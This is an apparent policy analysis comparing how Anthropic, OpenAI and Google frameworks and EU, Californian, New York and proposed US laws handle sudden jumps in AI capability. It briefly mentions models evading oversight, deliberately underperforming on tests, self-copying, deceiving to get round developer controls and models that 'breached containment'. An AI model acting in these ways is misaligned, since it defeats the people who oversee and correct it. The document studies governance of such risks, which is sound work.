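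METR later estimated the capability index at 1.9, also just short of two. People who saw the same evidence still disagreed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who concluded from METR's findings and the wording of Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic announced its own conclusion in documents for a planned sale of shares. The first version, filed on October 26, warned investors that the company might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 Anthropic added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. Two days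 later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

In the November 9 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, however, Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

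Some commitments in Anthropic's policy depend on whether a model is "highly capable", which the policy defines as crossing the automated-research threshold. For example, if a Risk Report covers such a model and is heavily redacted, Anthropic must send it to an outside reviewer. But Anthropic based its determination about the threshold on the pace of research across many models, including future ones that it did not name. It has not stated how much it expects those models to speed up research, or when, so readers cannot tell which model will be the first to count as highly capable, and it is harder to know which duties now apply.

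A company that waits for a benchmark trend to show faster progress will act late, because the trend shows it only after the research behind it has taken place. Acting on a forecast can avoid this delay, but it leaves outsiders with little to check. For example, METR could not discuss Anthropic's forecasts for future models because of redactions.

Under this trigger, a company that forecasts a rapid rise in capabilities can act before the new models exist. A jump trigger is almost the reverse, because it doesn't fire if the company forecast the rise correctly.

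Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to complete ambitious research projects on security, to log all critical AI development work and have AI systems search the logs for threats, and to assess its models' alignment systematically. It also aims to become better at finding weaknesses in its own safeguards than all the outsiders in its reward programmes combined. Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole, including security meant to withstand even well-resourced attackers (roughly the fourth of five levels set out by the research organisation RAND), but it does not promise to reach that level alone.

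### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, which the company applies separately to each area of risk. In the second version, from April 2025, OpenAI commits to assessing any new or updated system that could plausibly reach a threshold its existing safeguards do not address. The examples include new frontier models, as well as minor updates and smaller models derived from larger ones if their capabilities rise unexpectedly.

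OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open unprecedented new routes. Under the framework itself, a Critical capability must bring a real danger of a "qualitatively new threat vector", meaning a route to severe harm that has no close precedent. For example, a model that helps an experienced criminal gang write its attacks faster would amplify an existing threat, but one that lets someone with no training break into many well-defended companies in a weekend would create a new threat.

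"Qualitatively new" describes the threat, whether the model came to pose it gradually or through a jump. A model could improve abruptly on every benchmark and still only make familiar crimes quicker. OpenAI uses the phrase to explain why it set the Critical threshold where it did, but it classifies models using a more concrete definition for each area, such as the cybersecurity definition that Astra met.

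Because the concrete definitions describe fixed abilities, they also apply to later dangerous models, not just the first. Once GPT-6 Astra existed, the threat from its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was no longer unprecedented. If newness alone decided the category, this second dangerous model might escape the rating that the first one received.

Google and Anthropic use fixed baselines, because otherwise each generation of models would make the next one look less dangerous. Google measures the extra harm from a model's misuse against a world without generative AI. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best models of 2023.

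OpenAI imposed stricter controls on Astra on August 7, 2026, almost four weeks before it confirmed the Critical rating. These safeguards have to work during development, so waiting for certainty would have defeated their purpose. The rating covers only cybersecurity. Under the framework, Astra's skill at hacking is not evidence that it has reached the Critical level in biology.

If a model's capabilities jumped in an area that OpenAI does not classify, there would be no risk level for it to reach. The company is still developing threat models and tests for several abilities, including long-range autonomy, copying itself, undermining safeguards and deliberately underperforming in tests. It has moved persuasion out of the framework and deals with it through rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes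 how the company looks for other systemic risks, partly to comply with frontier safety laws.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on April 17, relies mainly on Critical Capability Levels. To set one, the company identifies the main ways a model could contribute to severe harm, then describes the minimum capabilities it would need to do so. The levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research.

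The April version of Google's framework added Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below the critical levels and cover harm that would be significant but not severe. There are two so far, one for weapons and one for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get round basic oversight and to discover and use details of its own situation. A model reaches the second when Google "cannot rule out" that it could significantly undermine human control. Intermediate levels make reclassification less abrupt because safeguards can increase in smaller steps. Anthropic has considered adding earlier thresholds with lighter requirements to its policy, at least for automated research.

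Google carries out a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, apart from some low-risk releases to small groups of testers. The assessment consists mainly of early-warning evaluations, which estimate how close the model is to a dangerous, or "critical", level of capability. Evaluators give the model suitable tools and computing time, because users will have them too. For each critical level, Google also sets a lower alert threshold to warn that a model could reach that level before the next full assessment.

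If models gain ten points between assessments, an alert ten points below the critical level is just early enough. If the pace doubles, the alert has to come twenty points below that level. Google may test more often or move its alert thresholds when the rate of progress suggests that its safety buffer is too small. This is a discretionary rate trigger, and it changes the testing rather than the model's risk category.

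Google decides whether to fully reassess later versions of a model based on how they have changed. After each round of post-training, it checks whether the new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better than the last version that received a full assessment. It looks at general benchmarks and at facts about the model, such as its size and origin, and may also run short versions of the early-warning tests. It does a new full assessment only if the improvement could materially undermine its original reasons for accepting the model's risks.

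That second condition makes sense because the size of a gain matters less than whether the earlier argument relied on the model lacking that ability. Suppose Google accepted an earlier version because it could not plan laboratory work. A modest improvement in planning experiments might invalidate that reasoning, while a large improvement in translation would not.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google examines it more closely and prepares a response plan. The plan will usually include safeguards, but if the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, Google may raise the alert threshold instead. If the model reaches the critical level, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to deploy. A "governance function" that the framework does not name must approve it. To protect the model's weights, Google recommends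 an enhanced version of RAND's second security level for misuse risks and the fourth level for models that can fully automate the company's AI research.

A model needs safeguards on use before external release and, for the research and misalignment levels, before high-risk internal use. Development can continue without them, although the model's weights still need adequate security. OpenAI's rule for Critical models is stricter about continued development.

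### How the three frameworks compare

In its December 2025 survey of twelve companies' frameworks, METR compared features such as capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on use, conditions for halting, the timing of tests and accountability. The three frameworks discussed here cover mostly the same topics, but they would treat the same model differently.

| | What can prompt a new assessment | Who decides | Cyber levels | Trigger for faster AI research |
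|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A report every 3–6 months; a significantly more capable public model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | None | Double the earlier pace, observed or expected |
| OpenAI | A new frontier model; an unexpected gain in an update | Leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | Two | Five times the 2024 pace for several months |
| Google | A new frontier model; a material gain in a later version | An unnamed governance function | One | Progress substantially faster than historical rates |

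A model's risk category depends on who built it as well as on what it can do. OpenAI puts a model as good at hacking as Astra in its highest category. Under Google's framework, the same model could reach the only cyber level, for which Google recommends fairly moderate security because it expects defenders to benefit from automation too. Under Anthropic's policy, the model's hacking ability alone would not cross any threshold. Only Google has a level for models that become unusually good at manipulating people, and it describes that level as exploratory.

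The triggers for faster research differ even more. Anthropic's is met if research moves at twice its earlier pace and AI is a plausible cause. OpenAI's April 2025 definition is met if AI produces a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps doing so for months, or if there is a superhuman AI research scientist. Google's level requires that people have already used the model to speed up progress, so an expectation like Anthropic's would not be enough.

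### What would happen to a model that beats its forecast

None of the three frameworks puts a model in a stricter category simply because its results were unexpected. The hypothetical model scored 125 when the trend predicted 115, and the stricter category starts at 130. OpenAI would have to assess it, even if it was only a minor update. Google would also assess it if the gain weakened the case for an earlier version. Anthropic would publish an analysis when it released the model if it judged the model significantly more capable than those it had already analysed. If the tests then confirmed that the dangerous ability was at 125, all three could keep the model in its current category.

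In the three frameworks, a change in a model's capabilities mainly affects how soon developers test the model and how far ahead of the danger they set a warning threshold.

A surprise can still lead to stricter safeguards indirectly, by making a dangerous level harder to rule out. OpenAI's August 7 decision worked this way, and Google has written the idea into its definition of stealth. In May 2025, Anthropic similarly applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model needed it. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the automated-research threshold then in force, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. It published a sabotage risk report anyway, as it had promised to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

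The indirect route depends on how much doubt the company will tolerate, which none of the frameworks quantifies. A cautious developer might change the model's risk category at 125 because its tests have a six-point margin of error, while another developer with equally rough tests might leave the category unchanged.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment. One limitation it lists is that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Anthropic treats a possible jump as a reason for less confidence in its conclusions, but has not added a separate safeguard for one.

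### Vague thresholds, self-assessment and revisions

Many of the terms that decide a model's category have no numbers attached, so two people could honestly disagree about whether the same jump counts. Anthropic has to judge whether a model is "significantly" more capable, and Google has to judge whether a gain is "material" or progress has "substantially" accelerated.

Both companies defend some vagueness. Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance because they might miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and because its best tests change often. Google notes that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing and that its judgements will often be partly subjective. These are good reasons not to tie a category to one benchmark, which may be obsolete within a year, but weaker reasons to leave "significantly" undefined, since a developer could announce before each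 test what result it would consider significant.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, takes such documents seriously but no longer literally. If a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, Mowshowitz would expect the developer to change the threshold or find some way to ignore the event, but would prefer the developer to honour it. If a model was obviously dangerous but technically fell short, the developer would probably act as though it had crossed. On this view, the wording of a trigger matters less than the judgement of the people who apply it, so adding a clause about jumps would change little.

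Those people work for the company that wants to release the model. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows the danger of relying on them. It examined Anthropic's February 2026 claim that its models posed very little risk of automating research in a catastrophic way. The claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, and METR did not think the report adequately supported it. In November, METR also found that the public version of the August report had understated the acceleration.

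Anthropic has responded by letting more people see its reasoning. At least 200 employees now receive each Risk Report in full, and the company must disclose where it has redacted the public version. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review and has had to approve the reviewer. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their disagreements. METR's criticisms are evidence that such reviews can be candid, but reviewers cannot change a model's category, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide.

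The companies also write the rules, and can rewrite them as a model approaches a threshold. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and two of them changed the definition of the automated research threshold, the one it was closest to crossing. Anthropic described the April change as a clarification, and the July change addressed a real ambiguity. But an outsider cannot easily tell whether a new definition is better or just more convenient for the company. The policy requires the board to approve changes and Anthropic to publish and explain them, so there is at least a record.

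Critics object most strongly to the loss of the commitment to pause. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that the older text clearly made Anthropic's commitment unconditional, so making it depend on other companies was a massive change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

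Anthropic replies that the risk to society depends on every developer. If it paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It adds that it can still pause whenever it thinks that wise. This explains why an unconditional promise to pause could do harm, but outsiders can rely much less on a freedom to pause than on a duty to do so.

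OpenAI and Google also take competitors' releases into account. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google considers whether similarly capable models are already available with few protections, in which case its own release would add little risk.

Because of these clauses, two equally large jumps can have different consequences. Suppose a trailing company's model goes from 110 to 135 on an index of dangerous capability while a rival's poorly protected model is already at 140. Under Google's approach, the trailing company might need fewer safeguards than its score suggests, because criminals can already use the rival's model. If the rival made the same 25-point gain, from 140 to 165, it could not use that argument, because nobody else would offer the new ability. Anthropic's promise to delay applies most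 clearly to a company in the rival's position, and only if that company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up.

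## How laws classify models and reclassify them

Developers decide how to classify their models under their own frameworks. A law can give that decision to a public authority, but the laws in force at the end of 2026 use much broader categories than the companies do. The European Union's AI Act has a single class for the most powerful general-purpose models, and California's law uses a compute threshold.

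### The EU's class of models with systemic risk

The AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and puts the most powerful in a class "with systemic risk". Developers of models in this class have extra duties, including assessing and reducing serious risks, reporting serious incidents and maintaining good cybersecurity.

Under *Article 51* of the Act, a model belongs to the class if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

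The Act therefore attaches an input trigger, the compute figure, to a level trigger, the model's capabilities. The developer of a model above the compute threshold can try to rebut the presumption, and a model below the threshold still belongs in the class if it is capable enough. Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.

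Read literally, that standard rises as the most advanced models improve. Suppose the best models score 140 on some index, so a new model at 138 roughly matches them. If a company then releases a model that scores 165, the next model to score 138 no longer comes close to the most advanced, although it is just as dangerous as the first model that scored 138. The Act's fixed compute threshold would still cover such a model if its training used enough compute. Google and Anthropic avoid this problem by using fixed baselines.

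The Commission must change the threshold when advances such as more efficient algorithms make that necessary, and it can add benchmarks. The consolidated text of July 27, 2026, which includes the changes from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), still sets the threshold at 10²⁵.

Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that it will. The deadline is easy to apply to compute, because a developer can work out the total before training ends, but harder to apply to capabilities. On a literal reading, the two weeks can start when the model acquires the capabilities, even if nobody has noticed, so a developer that tests late could miss the deadline without knowing it.

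The developer can argue in its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. This argument has to rest on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the systemic-risk class.

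### A dangerous model below the compute line

A hypothetical model is trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, 60% of the threshold. Its developer's tests find no capabilities that match those of the leading models, so the developer does not notify the Commission. Two months after release, security researchers connect the model to ordinary hacking tools, and it breaks into realistic copies of several well-defended hospital networks, an ability nobody had forecast.

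More training could push the model over the Act's threshold, which applies to cumulative compute. Under Recital 111, the total includes pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. If the developer uses another 5 × 10²⁴ operations to develop a new version, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the presumption applies.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that fine-tunes another company's model normally takes on a developer's duties for the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. But fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, which takes a tiny fraction of that compute, can bring out a dangerous ability.

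If nobody trains the model further, its status depends on what it can do. Three parties can start the process:

| Who acts | What they need | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | High-impact capabilities in the model | It must notify the Commission within two weeks |
| The scientific panel | Reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level, or that the model belongs in the class | It can alert the AI Office, and the Commission may investigate |
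| The Commission | Capabilities or impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities | It can designate the model as posing systemic risk |

The developer might reasonably doubt that it has to notify anyone, because a narrow jump doesn't clearly fit the definition of high-impact capabilities. Its model is exceptional at one thing and mediocre at the rest, but under Recital 111, tests for the class should be good predictors of generality as well as of risk.

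Designation by the Commission suits this case better. The Commission has to consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces as *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. They are the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark and evaluation results, the model's reach among businesses, and the number of registered end users. The break-ins would count mainly under the benchmark and evaluation criterion, which also covers the model's autonomy and tools.

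A model's reach could make it a candidate for the class even if its capabilities don't change. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

None of the seven criteria concerns how quickly an ability appeared or whether anyone predicted it, so an abrupt jump alone cannot move a model into the class. If the model had become equally good at hacking over ten small updates, the Commission would have the same grounds for designating it.

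### The scientific panel's alerts

A surprising jump in capabilities can still matter earlier in the procedure. Article 90 allows a panel of independent scientists to send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel needs only "reason to suspect" a risk or a misclassified model. It must give the relevant facts and its reasons, and it can include information it gathered itself.

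A result far above the forecast is a good reason for suspicion, because it suggests that the developer's other tests may have missed something too. In the hospital case, the panel could cite both the break-ins and the developer's failure to predict them. The Commission could then investigate what else the model can do.

The panel has 60 members, and at least a simple majority, or 31 votes, is needed to issue a qualified alert under the procedure that the consultancy Springflod reproduces in *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. A third of the members can also authorise a request for the Commission to demand documents from a developer, but the AI Office may refuse, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). After an alert, the Commission can seek information, evaluate the model and request measures from the developer.

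*Article 51* and *Article 52* are slightly inconsistent. *Article 51* does not restrict which kind of alert can lead to designation, but *Article 52* mentions alerts about a concrete risk and not alerts that a model meets the conditions for the class. This should make little practical difference, because the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative. *Recital 113* confirms that it can do this for models whose status was previously unknown.

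Delay is a more serious problem, because neither *Article 52* nor *Article 90* requires the Commission to act on an alert or sets a deadline for its response. *Recital 163* describes investigations as one likely follow-up, but an investigation alone does not put the model in the class. If the model has high-impact capabilities, the extra duties already apply in law, but a developer that disputes this might not carry them out in the meantime. If the model would instead qualify for having equivalent capabilities or impact, the duties begin only when the Commission designates it.

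Leaving the class is also slow. A developer whose model the Commission has designated must wait at least six months to request a reassessment, and must give detailed new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the request fails, the developer must wait another six months before trying again. Suppose the hospital break-ins depended on a setup error that gave the model extra access, as partly happened in the UK AI Security Institute's test of Astra. The developer could have to keep the designation for half a year because of a misleading jump.

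The Commission has reason to examine benchmark evidence carefully before acting on it. Kearns describes studies in which rewording questions, or changing the names in arithmetic problems, drastically altered models' scores. Kearns also found that capability estimates drawn from many benchmarks often reflect mainly the number of parameters. Annex XIII lists parameters and benchmark results separately, so the Commission could easily count the same evidence twice.

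Classification also depends heavily on what developers disclose. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, argue that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on developers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. Without that power, the Commission in the hospital case would have to take the developer's word for the 6 × 10²⁴ operations and the reassuring pre-release tests.

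The panel's members took up their posts in June 2026, too recently for anyone to judge how well the alerts work. In *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Commission reports that they have contributed questions to its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, after models from both companies breached containment. In late November the panel was still deciding the scope of its initial work on evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control.

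Systemic risk is also the Act's highest class for models, so a model already in that class stays there even if it goes from helping with simple scripts to hacking into banks unaided. The finer distinctions are in a separate code.

### Risk tiers in the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Its Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to define tiers of systemic risk by measurable capabilities, and allows them to add other measures, such as a model's tendencies. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

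Each developer chooses its own tiers and says which safeguards it will need at each one. It must also leave a safety margin for weak elicitation and for improvements after the assessment. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the developer must take further steps, which may include restricting or withdrawing the model. The tiers are therefore more like the companies' frameworks than an official scale, and two developers could put equally capable models in different tiers.

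The Code requires developers to estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. Suppose a developer writes in January that it expects to reach its next cyber tier in 18 to 24 months, and a model reaches that tier in June. The AI Office can then compare the forecast with the result, and has reason to ask whether the developer's other estimates are too slow. Developers only have to forecast new tiers, so the AI Office would have no such forecast to compare with a large jump within a tier.

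Under the Code, a developer must assess a model again if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its original case for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. The Code's examples include a material change in the model's capabilities through further training, new tools or more computing time for each answer. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must update its report to the AI Office before releasing the changed model. Google's framework has a similar test for later versions of a model.

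Under this rule, a model may need a new assessment even though nobody has trained it further, for example if it gains a team of agents and ten times the computing time. But a jump in capabilities need not trigger a new assessment if the safety case still holds.

Developers must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Between full evaluations, they must run lighter tests at trigger points they set in advance, based for example on elapsed time, training compute or stage of development. As in the companies' frameworks, an unexpected result can lead to earlier or more thorough testing. The model moves to a higher tier only if it meets that tier's definition.

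Someone at the company has to notice a jump in capabilities and act on it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) says developers must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. After a jump, the team that owns the risk may also be the team that wants to release the model, so it helps to have a separate assurance team that can check its decision.

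### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. The total includes operations used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

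California's statute has no equivalent of the EU's designation procedure. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations does not become a frontier model under the statute if it proves exceptionally good at hacking. Another round of training with just over 10²⁵ operations would make it one, even if that training added no dangerous capabilities. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

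Capability matters more once a model is covered. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the framework may have several tiers. The framework must also explain how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new public report. A jump in capabilities could trigger a new report under the developer's own criteria, but the statute has no stricter class for the model.

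SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. These include cases where a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A sudden change in a model's behaviour could therefore create a reporting duty within days without changing the model's status.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. It also covered some smaller models made by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law, including a $500 million revenue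 threshold.

The distillation clause was meant to address a weakness of compute thresholds, which is that a distilled model can inherit dangerous abilities from a much larger one at low cost. But the clause depended on the model's origin and cost, so it would not have covered a small model that acquired the same abilities in some other way, however suddenly they appeared.

### Proposals for official hazard levels in the United States

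Official hazard levels could separate models that the EU and California now treat alike. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short, unsigned American proposal, would have federal agencies create a common hazard scale within six months. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define the levels and the safeguards for each. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test it against real incidents.

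The proposal is based on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Nuclear categories depend largely on how much radioactive material a facility holds and how much harm an accident could do. A facility moves to a stricter category if a delivery takes it over the limit, whether or not the delivery was planned. The same approach for AI would be a level trigger, so an unexpected gain that stayed within a level would not change a model's category.

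A store of uranium can be weighed, but nobody can measure an AI model's abilities before training. The proposal would partly address this by placing federal examiners inside the leading companies, with full access to models and facilities, to review safeguards while the models are being built. Examiners who saw a jump at a checkpoint could apply the scale months before release. However, the proposal leaves the levels to the agencies and has no rule for a model whose level is uncertain, which is the situation OpenAI faced with Astra on August 7.

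According to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), the federal government has its own framework for evaluating frontier capabilities, but the White House decided not to release it. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the framework sorts models into levels or how it handles a sudden gain in capabilities.

Three bills in Congress would put more of the system into public law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release of an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act, the least prescriptive of the three, would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations to verify models, whereas the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test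 models before internal use and before release.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of these proposals that would regulate the speed of progress directly. It would allow the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, to require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". If a developer had agreed to a limit of ten points every six months on an index of dangerous capability, the hypothetical model that went from 110 to 125 would break it, even though the model would still be below 130, where the stricter category starts.

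This comes closer than any law now in force to attaching legal consequences to a jump itself. But it is a rate limit, so a gain of 15 points would break it even if the developer had predicted the gain exactly, while an unexpected gain within the limit would not. Breaching the company's limit would also not reclassify the model.

Hashim and colleagues think the draft's biggest problem is time. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Frontier models have recently gained about 16 points a year on Epoch AI's index. At that pace, they would gain about 24 points in 18 months, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

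### How medical-device law handles change

Medical-device regulators have dealt with changing software for longer. The United States puts devices in three classes, with the strictest rules for Class III. Whether a change needs a new review depends more on how it could affect patients than on the size of the improvement. A device cleared through the usual route for moderate risks needs a new review if the manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use. A fix that only returns the software to its original specification normally doesn't need one.

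Since 2022, manufacturers have also been able to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a plan for future changes. For example, the plan for a program that looks for strokes in brain scans might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on new scans as long as its error rates stay within set limits. The manufacturer can release an update that follows the plan without a new application. If retraining pushes the error rates outside those limits, or the manufacturer wants to use the program to look for tumours, the plan doesn't cover the change and the manufacturer may need a new review.

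The plan is effectively a forecast that the regulator has approved in advance. The regulator lets expected changes through and reviews unexpected ones, but the device usually stays in the same class after a review. A trigger based on surprise could work the same way for AI models.

A new type of device goes by default into Class III, which has the strictest rules, unless the manufacturer shows that it is substantially equivalent to a suitable device already on the market. A device with the same intended use but different technology can pass this test if the technology raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness and the evidence shows that the device is at least as safe and effective as the existing one. A device that fails the test goes into Class III even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

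This default resembles the extra rule that the argument for reclassification needs, under which a model whose safety evidence has lapsed belongs in the stricter class until it passes tests. But the default depends on a comparison with an existing device, so a sudden improvement alone would not trigger it if the old evidence were still enough to settle the safety questions. The developer of the model at 125 would have to show that its tests of earlier models still covered the new model's risks.

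The default also covered harmless inventions, so in 1997 Congress created a shorter route, called De Novo, for new devices of low or moderate risk. The FDA can place these devices in Class I or II after reviewing them. An AI regulator that copied the default would need a similar route. Otherwise, a model that unexpectedly became good at arithmetic would face the same rules as one that had learned to break into hospital computer systems.

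The comparison is limited because medical regulators judge a device largely by the use its manufacturer declares. Reviewers can test the stroke program for its declared use, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list everything people will do with it. A regulator would therefore have much more trouble deciding whether an unexpected ability fell outside the approved plan.

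## Whether a trigger should use pretraining loss, compute or capability scores

A regulator cannot list everything people might do with a model, so it needs something to measure, and the main candidates are training compute, pretraining loss and capability scores. Ideally, the measure would be available early, increase with the model's danger, be comparable across companies and be hard to manipulate. None of the candidates meets all four criteria. In late 2026, senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about how much to rely on loss.

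### Compute

Compute gives the earliest warning, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. It can also be compared across companies, because an arithmetic operation is much the same at each one. But outsiders usually have to estimate how much compute a developer used, and Kaplan says public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high.

But compute is a poor guide to danger. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models would not count as frontier models under California's law. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which a fixed compute threshold does not measure.

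In Anthropic's example of a normal year, algorithmic efficiency improves threefold. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. Soon after that, it would fall below the EU's threshold with the same abilities. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thinks loss is a much better basis than compute because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

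Compute has one advantage over pretraining loss, because it can also count reinforcement learning. If a developer spends 3 × 10²⁵ operations on pretraining and 8 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the model crosses California's threshold during the second stage, when its pretraining loss is already fixed.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose limiting how much compute a whole company uses to improve AI, rather than how much it uses for a single model. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so such a limit would also slow the search for better algorithms. Companies could relabel their work to avoid the limit, so Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research, and they ignore activities that use little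 compute. The limit could slow the whole field, but it couldn't determine which risk category a particular model belongs in.

### Pachocki's proposal

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki argued for loss as a shared measure for developers. Benchmarks soon become useless because models reach the top scores, whereas OpenAI has used the same kind of loss measurement for years. It has tracked loss privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

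KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), an article on a German news site, lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with each level of loss:

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful written reasoning, the starting point for reasoning models |
| Current models | Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
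| A newer model | About 0.76 | 2.14 | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

These small differences in loss compound over a long output, as small gains per token did in Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis of exact-match scores. A loss of 0.91 means that the model gives the correct token a geometric average probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%. Over 200 tokens of code, the lower loss makes the exact text about ten trillion times more probable (e^(200 × 0.15)). This ratio doesn't measure usefulness, because a useful program doesn't have to match one particular text.

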